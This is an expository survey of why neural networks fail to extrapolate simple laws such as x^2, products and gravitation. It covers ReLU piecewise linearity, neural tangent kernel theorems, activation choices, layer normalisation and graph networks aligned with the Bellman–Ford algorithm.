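# Why neural networks fail to extrapolate simple arithmetic and physical laws

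## What it means to extrapolate a law

Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the range of the examples a model learned from. People do it routinely with arithmetic and physical laws. Someone who can multiply three-digit numbers can also multiply thirty-digit ones on paper, and Newton's law of gravitation, F = G m1 m2 / r^2, works for spacecraft as well as moons. Artificial neural networks, the adjustable functions behind most current AI, usually do much worse. A network trained on products of numbers below 100 may predict such products almost perfectly but be very wrong for numbers in the thousands. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) traces this observation to two 1992 papers that reported failures on simple polynomials.

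### Networks and how they train

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) with many adjustable numbers θ, its weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, sees no conceptual difference between fitting a network to data and fitting a straight line or a cubic. In both cases, one picks a function with free parameters and then looks for the parameter values that match the data.

The simplest kind of neural network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each of its neurons multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, called the activation, to z. The neurons are arranged in layers, and each neuron takes all the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. Without the activation, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. A common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0,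 z), which outputs zero when z is negative and z otherwise. Each ReLU unit bends the network's output where its z crosses zero and adds no bend elsewhere, so the network is a piecewise-linear function.

Training means lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. For n examples (x_i, y_i) the usual squared loss is

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(x_i; θ) − y_i)^2.

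Gradient descent lowers the loss J by repeating a small step, θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where ε sets the step size. Hanada compares this to searching for the lowest point of a dark landscape by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it. The ball comes to rest in a hollow, which may not be the deepest one.

Practitioners check the result on a test set of held-back examples. Petersen and Zech (2024) explain in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that this practice assumes training examples and new examples are independent draws from one distribution. A good test score is therefore evidence of low average loss only on further draws from that distribution. Similarly, the best-known theorem about networks guarantees that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but only on a closed and bounded domain. As Hanada points out, the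 theorem guarantees only that good weights exist. It does not establish how many neurons they require or whether gradient descent can find them.

### The training range and the error outside it

The training range is the set of inputs from which the training examples come. Its technical name is the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the region where that distribution has nonzero probability. Prediction inside the range is interpolation, and prediction outside it is extrapolation.

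Take y = x^2, with training inputs spread over [−1, 1], and ask for the value at x = 10, where the right answer is 100. Here is a ReLU network with one layer of 20 units, its weights worked out on paper rather than by training:

N(x) = 1 − 1.9 max(0, x + 1) + 0.2 [max(0, x + 0.9) + max(0, x + 0.8) + … + max(0, x − 0.9)].

On [−1, 1], this is a chain of 20 straight segments whose ends lie exactly on the parabola. Its error is at most 0.0025, and its mean squared error on test points from the interval is about 0.000003. At x = 10 it gives 18.1, because the last segment continues with slope 1.9. A network with 200 units and segments a tenth as long has a maximum error inside the range 100 times smaller, and it gives 18.91 at x = 10. As more units are added, the answer approaches 19 but never exceeds it.

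The value 19 is not special either. Suppose the network has one more unit, c · max(0, x − 1), where c can be any number. This unit contributes 0 on [−1, 1] and 9c at x = 10, so it can make the answer at 10 any number without changing any prediction inside the range, or therefore any test score. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for noisy data. They also trained an MLP on x^2 for x between 1 and 2. Its average error, as a share of the average true value, was 1.2% inside that range and 85.1% between 2 and 10. For comparison, answering 4 (the value of x^2 at the edge of the training range) everywhere from 2 to 10 would give an error of about 90%.

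Xu and colleagues define the quantity to measure. Let g be the true function, f the trained network, ℓ a loss, and P a distribution over inputs outside the training range. Then

extrapolation error = E_{x ~ P} [ ℓ(f(x), g(x)) ],

the average loss on inputs drawn from P. The experimenter chooses P, and the choice matters a great deal. The line 2x − 1, to which the ever-finer networks tend on the right of the range, misses x^2 by 0.01 at x = 1.1, by 81 at x = 10 and by 9,801 at x = 100. Extrapolation errors from two papers mean little side by side unless the test ranges match.

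### Range, combination and length

An input can lie outside the training range because one of its values is too large or too small, as when a model trained on masses of 1 to 10 kilograms is tested on 1,000 kilograms. It can also lie outside the range because it combines familiar values in a new way. Suppose the training data for the law of gravity pair heavy bodies only with large distances and light bodies only with small ones. A heavy body at a small distance is then a new combination, but a table of each variable's minimum and maximum would not reveal the gap. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case for images, a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts.

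An input can also fall outside the training range by being longer than any training example. For example, a model trained to add numbers of up to ten digits might be given two twenty-digit numbers. Every digit is still between 0 and 9, but no training input had an eleventh digit. The same definition of extrapolation error covers this case, because it doesn't require inputs to be points on a line. Xu and colleagues apply it to graphs with more nodes than any training graph.

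An input can be new to a network and still lie inside its training range. There are about 10^20 pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, so if the training set is a uniform sample of them, almost every test pair from the same range will be new.

### The convex-hull objection

Under a different definition of "outside", almost every prediction from high-dimensional data would count as extrapolation, and it would be odd to say that networks fail at it. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training points, the smallest convex set that contains them. In the plane, that is the region inside a rubber band stretched round the points. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, a new point almost surely falls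 outside the hull as d grows, unless the sample has more than about 2^(d/2) / d points. For d = 100 that is roughly 10^13 points, and even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions.

The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took 30 of the 512 numbers that a pretrained image network uses to represent a picture, and measured what share of test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share was 14% for MNIST's handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet's photographs, and 0% for CIFAR's small photographs. They conclude that current models extrapolate nearly all the time, and that extrapolating in this sense is no sign of poor performance, since networks perform very well on such data.

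The geometry is right, and it shows that the hull is a bad guide to performance. But it doesn't address the failures on simple laws, because in both the theorem and the image experiments the new point comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A test photograph outside the hull is still inside the support of that distribution, so a test score is fair evidence about it. When the data stop at x = 1, the point x = 10 is outside the support, and a test score is no longer fair evidence. The hull can also include points far from any training data. For example, if the training inputs come from [−2, −1] and [1, 2], then 0 lies inside the hull but is at least 1 away from every training input. Most of the laws discussed here have few variables, so the boundaries of the hull and the support nearly coincide. The hull of a few thousand random triples of m1, m2 and r fills almost all of the box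 they come from.

A bell curve gives some probability to every number, so no number lies outside its support, even though a value forty standard deviations from the mean will never turn up in practice. Experiments that draw inputs from a bounded interval avoid this problem. For photographs, the support remains an idealisation because nobody can write down their distribution.

### Short rules and causal mechanisms

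Data from [−1, 1] leave the value at 10 open, yet almost anyone shown those points would answer 100, presumably because x^2 is much shorter than any other rule that fits them. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald makes this preference precise, starting from the remark that any regularity in data allows a shorter description of the data. One line of code can produce a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001, while a record of 10,000 coin tosses takes a program about as long as the record. Measurements such as a table of drop heights and fall times can also be shortened, to the list of heights, the coefficients of a quadratic that expresses Newton's law, and the small differences between the measured and predicted times.

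The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints them and halts. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes it by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. No program can compute it in every case, so practical methods settle for a restricted language (polynomials, say) and minimise the description length

L(H) + L(D | H),

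the bits needed to state a hypothesis H plus the bits needed to state the data D with its help, which in effect means stating its errors. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe this procedure as a practical approximation of Kolmogorov complexity.

By this standard the parabola is clearly the best of the three. The rule x^2 takes a few symbols and leaves no errors. The network N takes a longer formula and leaves an error at almost every data point, and x^2 + c · max(0, x − 1) has an extra term that explains none of the data. But shortness does not always settle the choice. Aguilar and colleagues compare x^2 with an exponential equivalent to 4^(x − 1). The two agree exactly at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.26 in between, so a small sample from that range with noise of similar size cannot distinguish them, and their formulas are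 almost equally long. At x = 10, x^2 gives 100 and the exponential gives 262,144.

Research on causation offers one reason why the shortest rule should hold elsewhere. A causal mechanism is the process that determines the value of one quantity from the values of its causes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of altitude and average temperature at weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The overall statistics differ because the countries have different mixes of altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both. A model that predicts temperature from altitude therefore carries over from one country to the other, while a model that predicts altitude from temperature does not. The paper generalises this to the principle that mechanisms are autonomous modules, so a change in one, or in the inputs that reach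 it, leaves the others unchanged.

Lemeire and Dirkx proposed a principle that links causal mechanisms to short descriptions. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) states it as the postulate that the shortest joint description of several variables consists of separate descriptions of the mechanisms that produce them. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, recast causal inference more generally in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Liang, Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression*, explain the intuition with an example in which someone compressing many reports of falling objects saves space by storing "something falls at 9.8 m/s^2" once and reusing it for apples in Europe and iron balls in Asia.

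This remains a postulate, and even if the mechanism stays the same, its form still has to be recovered. If some Swiss stations are higher than every Austrian one, the same physical process operates there, but a curve fitted to the Austrian stations may still have the wrong shape at those heights. Only the right form of the rule would help, and a preference for short rules is an assumption about what that form is. Ordinary training makes no such assumption explicitly. Liang and colleagues observe that two models with identical outputs have identical loss, even if only one stores a single reusable rule. They are discussing the loss of language models, but the same is true of squared loss.

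### Three explanations of failure

A failure outside the training range may come from the data, the architecture or the training, and each has its own test.

A network may fail to extrapolate because the data do not determine the law. This is true of data from any limited range. For example, adding c · max(0, x − 1) to a function changes it only above x = 1, so data below that point cannot rule the term out. Underdetermination therefore explains a particular failure only when a sensible inductive bias (a learner's preference for one continuation of the data over others that fit equally well) would not have helped either. A small noisy sample of x^2 between 1 and 2 is such a case. Clean data on x^2 between −1 and 1 are not, because a preference for short formulas would select x^2.

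The architecture may be unable to express the law. For example, no finite ReLU network can equal x^2 for every real x, because its graph consists of finitely many straight pieces and so is straight far enough from zero, while a parabola curves everywhere. In such cases, more data and longer training can help only within the range the training data cover.

A network can also fail to extrapolate because training does not find the right weights, even though they exist. For example, two ReLU units can add any two real numbers exactly, because a + b = max(0, a + b) − max(0, −a − b). If a trained ReLU network with at least two units fails to add large numbers, training has not found weights that the architecture allows.

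Aguilar and colleagues give a slightly different list of requirements for extrapolation: a representation of the inputs that suits the law, a class of models that can express the law in that representation, and enough coverage by the data. They do not list training separately, but one of their results suggests that they should. They gave an MLP the logarithms of x and y, which turn y = x^2 into a straight line. It still erred by 83.3% outside the training range, while linear regression on the same logarithms erred by 3.2%. They attribute the MLP's error to the wrong class of models. But an MLP can represent a straight line, or approximate one as closely as needed on a bounded interval, so the more likely cause is that training settled on a different curve.

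## What has been proved about predictions far from the data

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer computes

f(x) = b + Σ a_i max(0, w_i x + b_i).

The graph of f can bend only at its knots, the points x = −b_i / w_i where units switch on or off. To the right of the last knot, only the units with positive w_i are on, so f has the constant slope Σ a_i w_i, summed over those units. The slope is also constant to the left of the first knot, where the units with negative w_i are on instead. Further layers add only finitely many knots, so f is still linear beyond the outermost ones.

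The network N from the previous section follows x^2 on [−1, 1] with knots every 0.1. If the knots are every 0.2 instead, the last segment has slope (1 − 0.64) / 0.2 = 1.8, and the prediction at x = 10 falls from 18.1 to 1 + 9 × 1.8 = 17.2, while the true value is 100. Knots a distance h apart give a last slope of 2 − h and an error of (x − 1)(x − 1 + h) at any x beyond 1. This error grows roughly with the square of the distance from the edge.

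Inside the range, the largest error of such a chain of segments is h^2/4. Lowering every segment by half that amount reduces the largest error to h^2/8, and no chain with the same number of pieces can do better. The architecture therefore limits accuracy inside the range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared 24 trained ReLU networks, covering eight widths with three random starts each, with this smallest possible error. The networks' largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times as large, and 23 of the 24 did worse than the chain with its knots on the curve.

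In another test, Rocha and colleagues fitted x^2 on [−3, 3] with networks of twelve units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of knots in use rose only from 10 to 12, so the extra data mostly improved the placement of the knots. A knot outside the range would not improve the fit to data inside it, so training on those data does not favor placing one there.

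### The neural tangent kernel

Counting a network's linear pieces proves that its output eventually becomes a straight line, but not where the last knot is. A network with well-placed knots out to x = 1,000 could follow the parabola far past the data. Whether it does depends on training, so a useful theorem has to describe what gradient descent produces. The main tool for this is the neural tangent kernel.

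Suppose gradient descent takes one small step on a single example (x', y'). Up to a constant factor, the weights change by −ε (f(x') − y') ∇f(x'), where ∇f(x') lists the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The prediction at some other input x then moves by about −ε (f(x') − y') Θ(x, x'), where

Θ(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x').

The kernel Θ measures how much a correction to the network's output at x' also changes its output at x. In an ordinary network, Θ changes as the weights change. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that, with suitably scaled random starting weights, Θ approaches a fixed function as the layers become infinitely wide and stays the same throughout training.

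Once Θ is fixed, training becomes a linear problem whose end point has a closed form. Leaving out the network's random output before training, which averages to zero, the trained network predicts

f(x) = Σ c_i Θ(x, x_i),

where the numbers c_i make f(x_i) equal to y_i at every training point. Many functions built from the kernel fit the data, and this one has the smallest norm (a measure of the size of its coefficients). The kernel thus makes the network's inductive bias explicit. To find out what the network predicts far from the data, one works out how Θ(x, x_i) behaves when x is far away.

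### The slope settles at a rate of 1/t

Xu and colleagues carried this out for a ReLU MLP with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss. They call it a two-layer network because it has two sets of weights. Their Theorem 1 concerns any direction v from the origin and the point tv at distance t along it. As t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β_v h for every h > 0,

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction. The average slope between the two points comes within δ of β_v at a distance of order 1/δ. In other words, the discrepancy is O(1/t), and going ten times further out makes the bound on it ten times smaller.

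The proof is mostly geometric. An infinitely wide network has units with weight vectors w in every direction, and a unit is on at x when w · (x, 1) ≥ 0, where the 1 is for the bias. Each unit that is on contributes a linear function of x, so the prediction can bend along the ray only where units switch on or off. Dividing by t shows that a unit's state at tv depends on the sign of w · (v, 1/t). As t grows, the vector (v, 1/t) turns towards (v, 0), and the angle between them is arctan(1/t), less than 1/t. A unit still has to switch only if its boundary lies between these two vectors, and the share of such units is proportional to the angle.

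The few units that switch between t and t + h have a vanishing effect on the average slope as t grows, even though the input grows with t. The share of units that switch is of order h / (t(t + h)), and each one's effect on the average slope is at most of order (t + h)/h. The product is of order 1/t.

The theorem goes further than the remark that a ReLU network has finitely many pieces. An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many, so counting pieces can't show that it becomes straight, and the straightness has to come from the solution that training selects. The theorem also gives a rate, O(1/t). However, it makes strong assumptions, namely one hidden layer, infinite width and infinitesimal training steps. The constant hidden in O(1/t) also depends on the data and the direction, so the theorem doesn't give the distance at which a particular network will be straight.

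Xu and colleagues therefore tested ordinary networks with two or four layers, 64 to 512 units per layer, and various learning rates, batch sizes and ways of setting the initial weights. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they drew 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each, starting at the edge of the training range and moving outwards. They fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction and computed R^2, the share of the variation that the line accounts for. More than 96% of the values were above 0.99, although the paper's main text describes them as "always" above it. The parabola x^2, sampled from x = 1 to x = 11, would score about 0.955, so the threshold is strict enough to tell a parabola from a line, but not by a wide margin. In most directions, the predictions began to follow a straight line almost as soon as they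 left the training range.

The errors followed the same pattern. Networks trained on linear functions extrapolated across many settings, and so did some trained on the L1 norm |x_1| + … + |x_d|, which has corners but is linear along every ray from the origin. Networks trained on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots did not extrapolate.

Theorem 1 thus implies that a ReLU network cannot extrapolate laws that keep curving along such rays. The product ab is one such law, since it grows as t^2 when both factors grow in proportion to t. The theorem does not rule out Newton's law of gravitation, because m1 m2 / r^2 stays constant when both masses and the distance are multiplied by t, and the graph of a constant is a straight line. Gravity is still hard for a ReLU network because the force grows without limit as r shrinks towards zero with the masses fixed, whereas the network's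 output is bounded on any bounded region.

### When a linear law is learned

A network extrapolates even a linear law correctly only if it has the right training data. Suppose the target is y = x and every training input is positive. In the simplest version of the kernel theory, with one input and no biases, the units with negative weights output 0 at every training point. The data therefore don't constrain these units, and the solution with the smallest norm leaves them out. The trained network computes max(0, x), which equals x for positive inputs but 0 for negative ones. Adding one training example at x = −1 corrects the error.

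Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, in d dimensions, 2d examples are enough to recover a linear law exactly if they consist of d mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives. In an exact kernel computation on 100 rotated sets of such points, they found a test error of zero to machine precision. Their Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked points with a condition on the training range. If the range contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin, the predictions converge to the linear law everywhere as the number of examples grows.

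The directions of the training points matter because the proof uses a kernel without biases, and any function f built from it satisfies f(tx) = t f(x) for positive t. A linear law does too, so if the network is right at one point on a ray from the origin, it is right along the whole ray. Ordinary linear regression needs only d independent points because its functions have no bends. An MLP can also fit those points with functions that bend between rays, so it needs data along every ray.

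In the corresponding experiments, Xu and colleagues trained networks on inputs with up to 32 dimensions, drawn from ranges reaching 5 or 10 from the origin, and tested them as far out as 50. Errors were small when the training range covered all directions. They were much larger when one coordinate was fixed at 0.1 during training, or when some or all training coordinates were only positive or only negative.

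This matters for physical data because masses and distances are never negative. Negative test inputs will not occur either, but the training data may also cover the positive directions poorly. For example, masses between 9 and 10 kilograms paired with distances between 1 and 2 metres cover only a narrow range of directions from the origin. Subtracting the mean from each input, a routine step, puts the origin inside the range of the training data. But a linear law then usually gains a constant term, which Theorem 2 as stated does not include.

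ReLU networks can also extrapolate some nonlinear laws. Rocha and colleagues give the example of |x|, which a ReLU network extrapolates with essentially zero error when trained on an interval containing the corner. They contrast this with a sawtooth of fifty teeth, only three of which appear in the training data. A ReLU network can represent all fifty, but the data do not show where the other 47 are. The network fails on the sawtooth because of the data, whereas it fails on the parabola because of its architecture. Rocha and colleagues develop this contrast into a general thesis about exact representation.

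### Other activations

Xu and colleagues also tested networks with other activations, and found that these extrapolate well when the activation resembles the target. Units that square their input are the clearest case. With two layers, such a network computes Σ a_i (w_i · x)^2, which is a quadratic form whatever the weights are. A network that matches a quadratic target on [−1, 1] therefore also matches it on [−5, 5]. In the experiments, the two-layer networks did extrapolate quadratic targets correctly.

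Four-layer networks of the same kind did not. They square three times, so they can compute polynomials of degree up to 8, whose high-power terms can be negligible inside the training range but large outside it. For example, a stray term of 0.001 x^8 adds at most 0.001 on [−1, 1] but about 391 at x = 5. The extra depth therefore allows more functions that fit the training data closely but are wrong outside its range.

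Networks with tanh units extrapolated only one of the targets, a sum of tanh functions, and only when the training range was wide enough. Networks with cosine units were so hard to train that Xu and colleagues reported results only for one or two inputs and left out runs with large training errors. Ziyin and colleagues designed a different periodic activation that was meant to be easier to train.

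Sigmoid units, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, make a network's predictions level off far from the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x^2 over [−3, 3], where the target reaches 9 at either edge. Outside that range, the predictions kept rising before flattening near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The height of each plateau depends on which units remain active on that side, and the target's value at the edge does not determine it.

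The GELU, common in the transformers behind language models, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive z and nearly zero for large negative z. A GELU network fitted to a symmetric curve such as x^2 usually grows on both sides of the data, because it generally uses input weights of both signs. For example, two GELU units with input weights 1 and −1 add up to x · erf(x/√2), where erf is the error function, and this sum grows like |x|.

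Rocha and colleagues measured this on a network of 64 GELU units trained on x^2 over [−3, 3]. After training, the network had 34 positive and 30 negative input weights, and its output had a slope of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It predicted about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 grew without limit on both sides. The other fit the curve poorly and had only positive input weights. These measurements cover only one curve, but the slopes follow from the GELU formula, so there is little doubt about the cause.

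### What flattening does and does not explain

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the predictions of tanh and sigmoid networks of any depth with one input x flatten out as x grows large in either direction. Each first-layer unit receives the sum z = wx + b, whose magnitude grows with that of x unless w is zero. Since tanh(z) differs from 1 or −1 by at most 2e^(−2|z|), the first layer's outputs approach fixed values exponentially fast. The next layer then receives nearly constant inputs, so its outputs also settle, and the same happens in each later layer up to the prediction.

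The proof is about x going to infinity. Dakhmouche and Gorji's main text says the network converges to a constant "as it approaches the border of the training domain", but this does not follow from the proof. The function 100 tanh(0.01x) is a tanh network with a single unit. On [−1, 1] it differs from x by less than 0.00004, and at x = 10 it still gives 9.97. It levels off at 100 only when x is in the hundreds. In a trained example, the output of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network more than doubled beyond the training data. How soon a network flattens depends on its weights, which the theorem does not limit.

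Dakhmouche and Gorji also emphasize that a tanh network satisfies a polynomial differential equation with constant solutions. This property does not distinguish networks from physical laws, because y' = y and y'' = −y, the equations of the exponential and the sine, also have a constant solution, zero.

Dakhmouche and Gorji's more ambitious Proposition 1 covers any model whose functions all satisfy the same linear differential equation with constant coefficients. They assert that for every M and ε, some smooth function g fits the data to within a total error of ε but differs from every function in the model by more than M somewhere. To prove this, they start with a function g_0 that is far from every function in the model, then add a small bump at each of the n data points to bring g_0 close to the label there.

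The printed proof caps the height of each bump at ε/n, which is too small to guarantee the promised fit. If g_0 misses a label by 5 and ε/n is 0.01, the bump can reduce the error only to 4.99. The statement is still true and can be proved briefly. If p is a smooth function through all the data points, and q is a smooth function that is zero at those points but lies outside the model's space of functions, then g = p + λq fits the data exactly. A large enough λ puts g as far from the model as one likes.

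Even with this repair, the proposition reveals little about extrapolation. It measures the difference over an interval that contains the data, so g may differ from the model between two neighbouring data points. The assumption also fails for ordinary tanh and sigmoid MLPs. If all such networks satisfied one equation of this kind, they could not approximate every continuous function, but the universal approximation theorem guarantees that they can. The assumption does hold for quadratic polynomials, which all satisfy y''' = 0. This restriction, presented as a defect in Proposition 1, is why a quadratic fitted to clean data from x^2 extrapolates perfectly.

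Dakhmouche and Gorji propose combining sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. The combination cut the average squared error outside the training range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine and from 0.218 to 0.149 on a quadratic, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on tanh. On electricity data, the error fell from 15.0 to 11.5 over the shortest test window but only from 12.2 to 12.0 over the longest. Their theorem implies that a sum of sigmoid networks also flattens eventually, so any gain on a sine or a quadratic can last only for a limited distance.

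### Linear growth or a drift to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that the predictions of networks with high-dimensional inputs often move towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar, so ReLU networks do not always extrapolate in a straight line. The constant is close to what the paper calls the optimal constant solution, which is the best prediction a network could make if it ignored the input. For squared loss, this is the average training label. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

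Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks (the standard design for images) and transformers on eight datasets of images and text, using three loss functions. The test sets contained blurred, noisy or redrawn pictures, images from other sources, or reviews by other customers. They scored each test set by how easily a simple classifier could tell it from the training set. The higher the score, the closer the predictions tended to be to the constant.

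Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the later layers, where the weights respond mainly to a few directions that are common in training data. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. They also calculated what a trained network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero, and the result was close to the optimal constant.

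This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the two results concern different kinds of distance. Xu and colleagues move an input outwards along a ray, so that its magnitude grows without limit. A rotated digit or a sketch of a dog has pixel values of ordinary size in an unfamiliar arrangement. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of norm at most 1, and its main result is that the output is small if the signal in some layer misses a particular direction. They hypothesise that unfamiliar inputs do miss it, and their measurements support this.

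That theory covers ReLU networks with no biases, except possibly at the output. Without any biases, f(tx) = t f(x) for any t > 0. If an unusual input x gives an output of 0.01, then 1,000x gives 10. An output bias b shifts both values equally and doesn't change the growth. The same network can therefore be nearly constant on unusual inputs of normal size and grow linearly on very large ones.

The drift towards a constant also has exceptions among inputs of normal size. Kang and colleagues report that images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger signals than normal images, and predictions further from the constant. When a network estimated age from faces, its predictions moved towards the constant if the pictures were blurred, but away from it if they contained speckled noise. The noise raised the predicted ages, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles.

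Later work has tried to identify which features of a network determine which of the two behaviours occurs. Rocha and colleagues point to three: a classifier's outputs are probabilities and cannot diverge, normalisation layers keep signals bounded, and high-dimensional inputs can leave little more than the biases to determine the output. The first two cannot fully explain the drift, because it also appears in models trained with squared loss, whose outputs have no upper limit, and Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in networks trained on digits and photographs, with and without normalisation.

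For large inputs, though, normalisation makes a provable difference. A layer norm subtracts the layer's mean from each unit's value and divides the result by the layer's standard deviation. When an input is scaled up, the sums in a ReLU layer grow in nearly the same proportion, and the division cancels the growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) uses the neural tangent kernel to prove a result for infinitely wide, fully connected ReLU networks of any depth. Without a layer norm, some finite training set makes the prediction, averaged over random starts, grow without limit, whereas a single layer norm anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for every training set.

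The bound follows from the kernel formula. A layer norm keeps Θ(x, x) below some constant C for all x. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the n training inputs, then

|f(x)| ≤ max |y_i| · √(C n / λ).

Ziomek and colleagues print the theorem with the square root of max |y_i| instead. That cannot be right, because doubling every label doubles the kernel's prediction, but the error does not affect the conclusion that the prediction is bounded. They also show that the result depends on training, because some of the weights that minimise the training loss give arbitrarily large outputs even with a layer norm.

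Bounded predictions can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The networks without a layer norm continued the local trend at the edge of the training data, which is right for the line, but those with one levelled off on all three targets and so got even the line wrong.

A plateau in the predictions improved accuracy in a test on real data. Networks were trained to predict a measure of structural difference on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested on larger proteins. On the larger proteins, networks with a layer norm had an R^2 of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for those without, though the two kinds performed almost equally inside the training range. The networks without a layer norm made more extreme predictions.

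Ziomek and colleagues also suggest why the growth rarely shows up with images, though they do not test the explanation directly. Their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that point in broadly similar directions, but in very high dimensions most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular, which makes the kernel almost constant for moderate magnitudes. Simple laws have few variables, and these often change by large factors, so Theorem 1 is more relevant to such laws.

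### Building the nonlinearity into the network

If an MLP extrapolates only roughly linear functions, one remedy is to design the network so that its MLPs have only linear functions to learn. Xu and colleagues call this linear algorithmic alignment. Suppose a network contains several MLP modules and would compute the target if each were replaced by some linear function. They hypothesize that gradient descent can then learn the target everywhere, to any desired accuracy, from some training sets with a limited range. The nonlinear steps must already be in the architecture or in the way the inputs are represented.

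Their main example is the shortest path through a network of roads. The Bellman–Ford algorithm starts from a source and repeatedly updates the distance d to each junction u:

d_new(u) = min over neighbours v of [d(v) + w(v, u)],

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. If u has neighbours at distances 3 and 7 from the source, along roads of length 5 and 2, the update gives min(8, 9) = 8. With every length a thousand times larger, the same rule gives 8,000.

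A graph neural network has a similar structure. It keeps some numbers for each node, applies an MLP to each pair of neighbours, and combines the results. If it combines them by taking the minimum, the MLP only has to learn d(v) + w(v, u), which is linear. Most graph networks add the results instead. Each road then enters the sum before the network can compare it with the others, and the MLPs have to recover the smallest value from a total. One way is to use the approximation

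min(a_1, …, a_k) ≈ −(1/λ) log Σ exp(−λ a_i)

with a large λ. This involves an exponential and a logarithm, and a ReLU MLP can imitate either of them only inside its training range.

*Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) analyses the individual weights of a small network that takes minima, for one step of the Bellman–Ford algorithm. It derives conditions under which the sum inside each ReLU of the neighbour module is always positive. Each ReLU then passes its sum on unchanged, so the module is exactly linear and the network performs approximately one Bellman–Ford update.

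Xu and colleagues tested such networks on graphs with sizes, structures and road lengths absent from the training data. The networks that took minima extrapolated much better than those that added, although the two differed less inside the training range. Errors were also higher when the training graphs had very few or very many connections than when they had a moderate number. A plausible reason for the errors with few connections is that a graph with only one route between any two nodes never requires a choice, so training on it provides little evidence about the minimum.

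The hypothesis has not been proved in general. Xu and colleagues prove it for a one-layer network that takes a maximum at the end, on the simpler task of finding the largest number of connections any node in a graph has. The proof requires the training graphs to vary enough in their largest and smallest numbers of connections per node, and in how many nodes have each. Cycles don't meet this condition because every node in a cycle has two neighbours. Networks trained on cycles extrapolated poorly to graphs of 50 to 100 nodes.

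Complete graphs, in which every node connects to every other, also fail the condition, because the largest and smallest numbers of connections per node are always equal. Yet networks trained on them extrapolated well. Xu and colleagues treat this result as consistent with the theorem, but it shows that the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

The nonlinearity can also be supplied by transforming the inputs. If the target is quadratic in x, an MLP that receives x^2 instead of x only has to learn a linear function. Xu and colleagues transformed the inputs in this way to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, and they interpret earlier arithmetic networks with logarithm and exponential layers as building the same idea into the architecture. In each case, someone had to know or search for the right nonlinearity.

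An MLP can fail to extrapolate even when the target is linear, as the one that Aguilar and colleagues trained on logarithms did. Theorem 2 does not cover that experiment, because the logarithms of numbers between 1 and 2 are never negative. A network of finite width with biases can fit a short stretch of line closely and still have the wrong slope beyond it.

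## Experiments with single curves

### Early tests

The simplest tests of extrapolation use a single known curve, because the experimenter can compute the right answer at any distance from the data. The earliest such tests that Xu and colleagues cite are in two 1992 papers on simple polynomials, one by Barnard and Wessels and the other by Haley and Soloway. In July 1993, Henry Choy asked on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, how anyone could be sure that a network trained on cos x between −π and π would still give cos x elsewhere. Armstrong (1993) replied that nobody could, and that the best hope was an output near −1 everywhere outside that range, because cos x is −1 at both ends of it.

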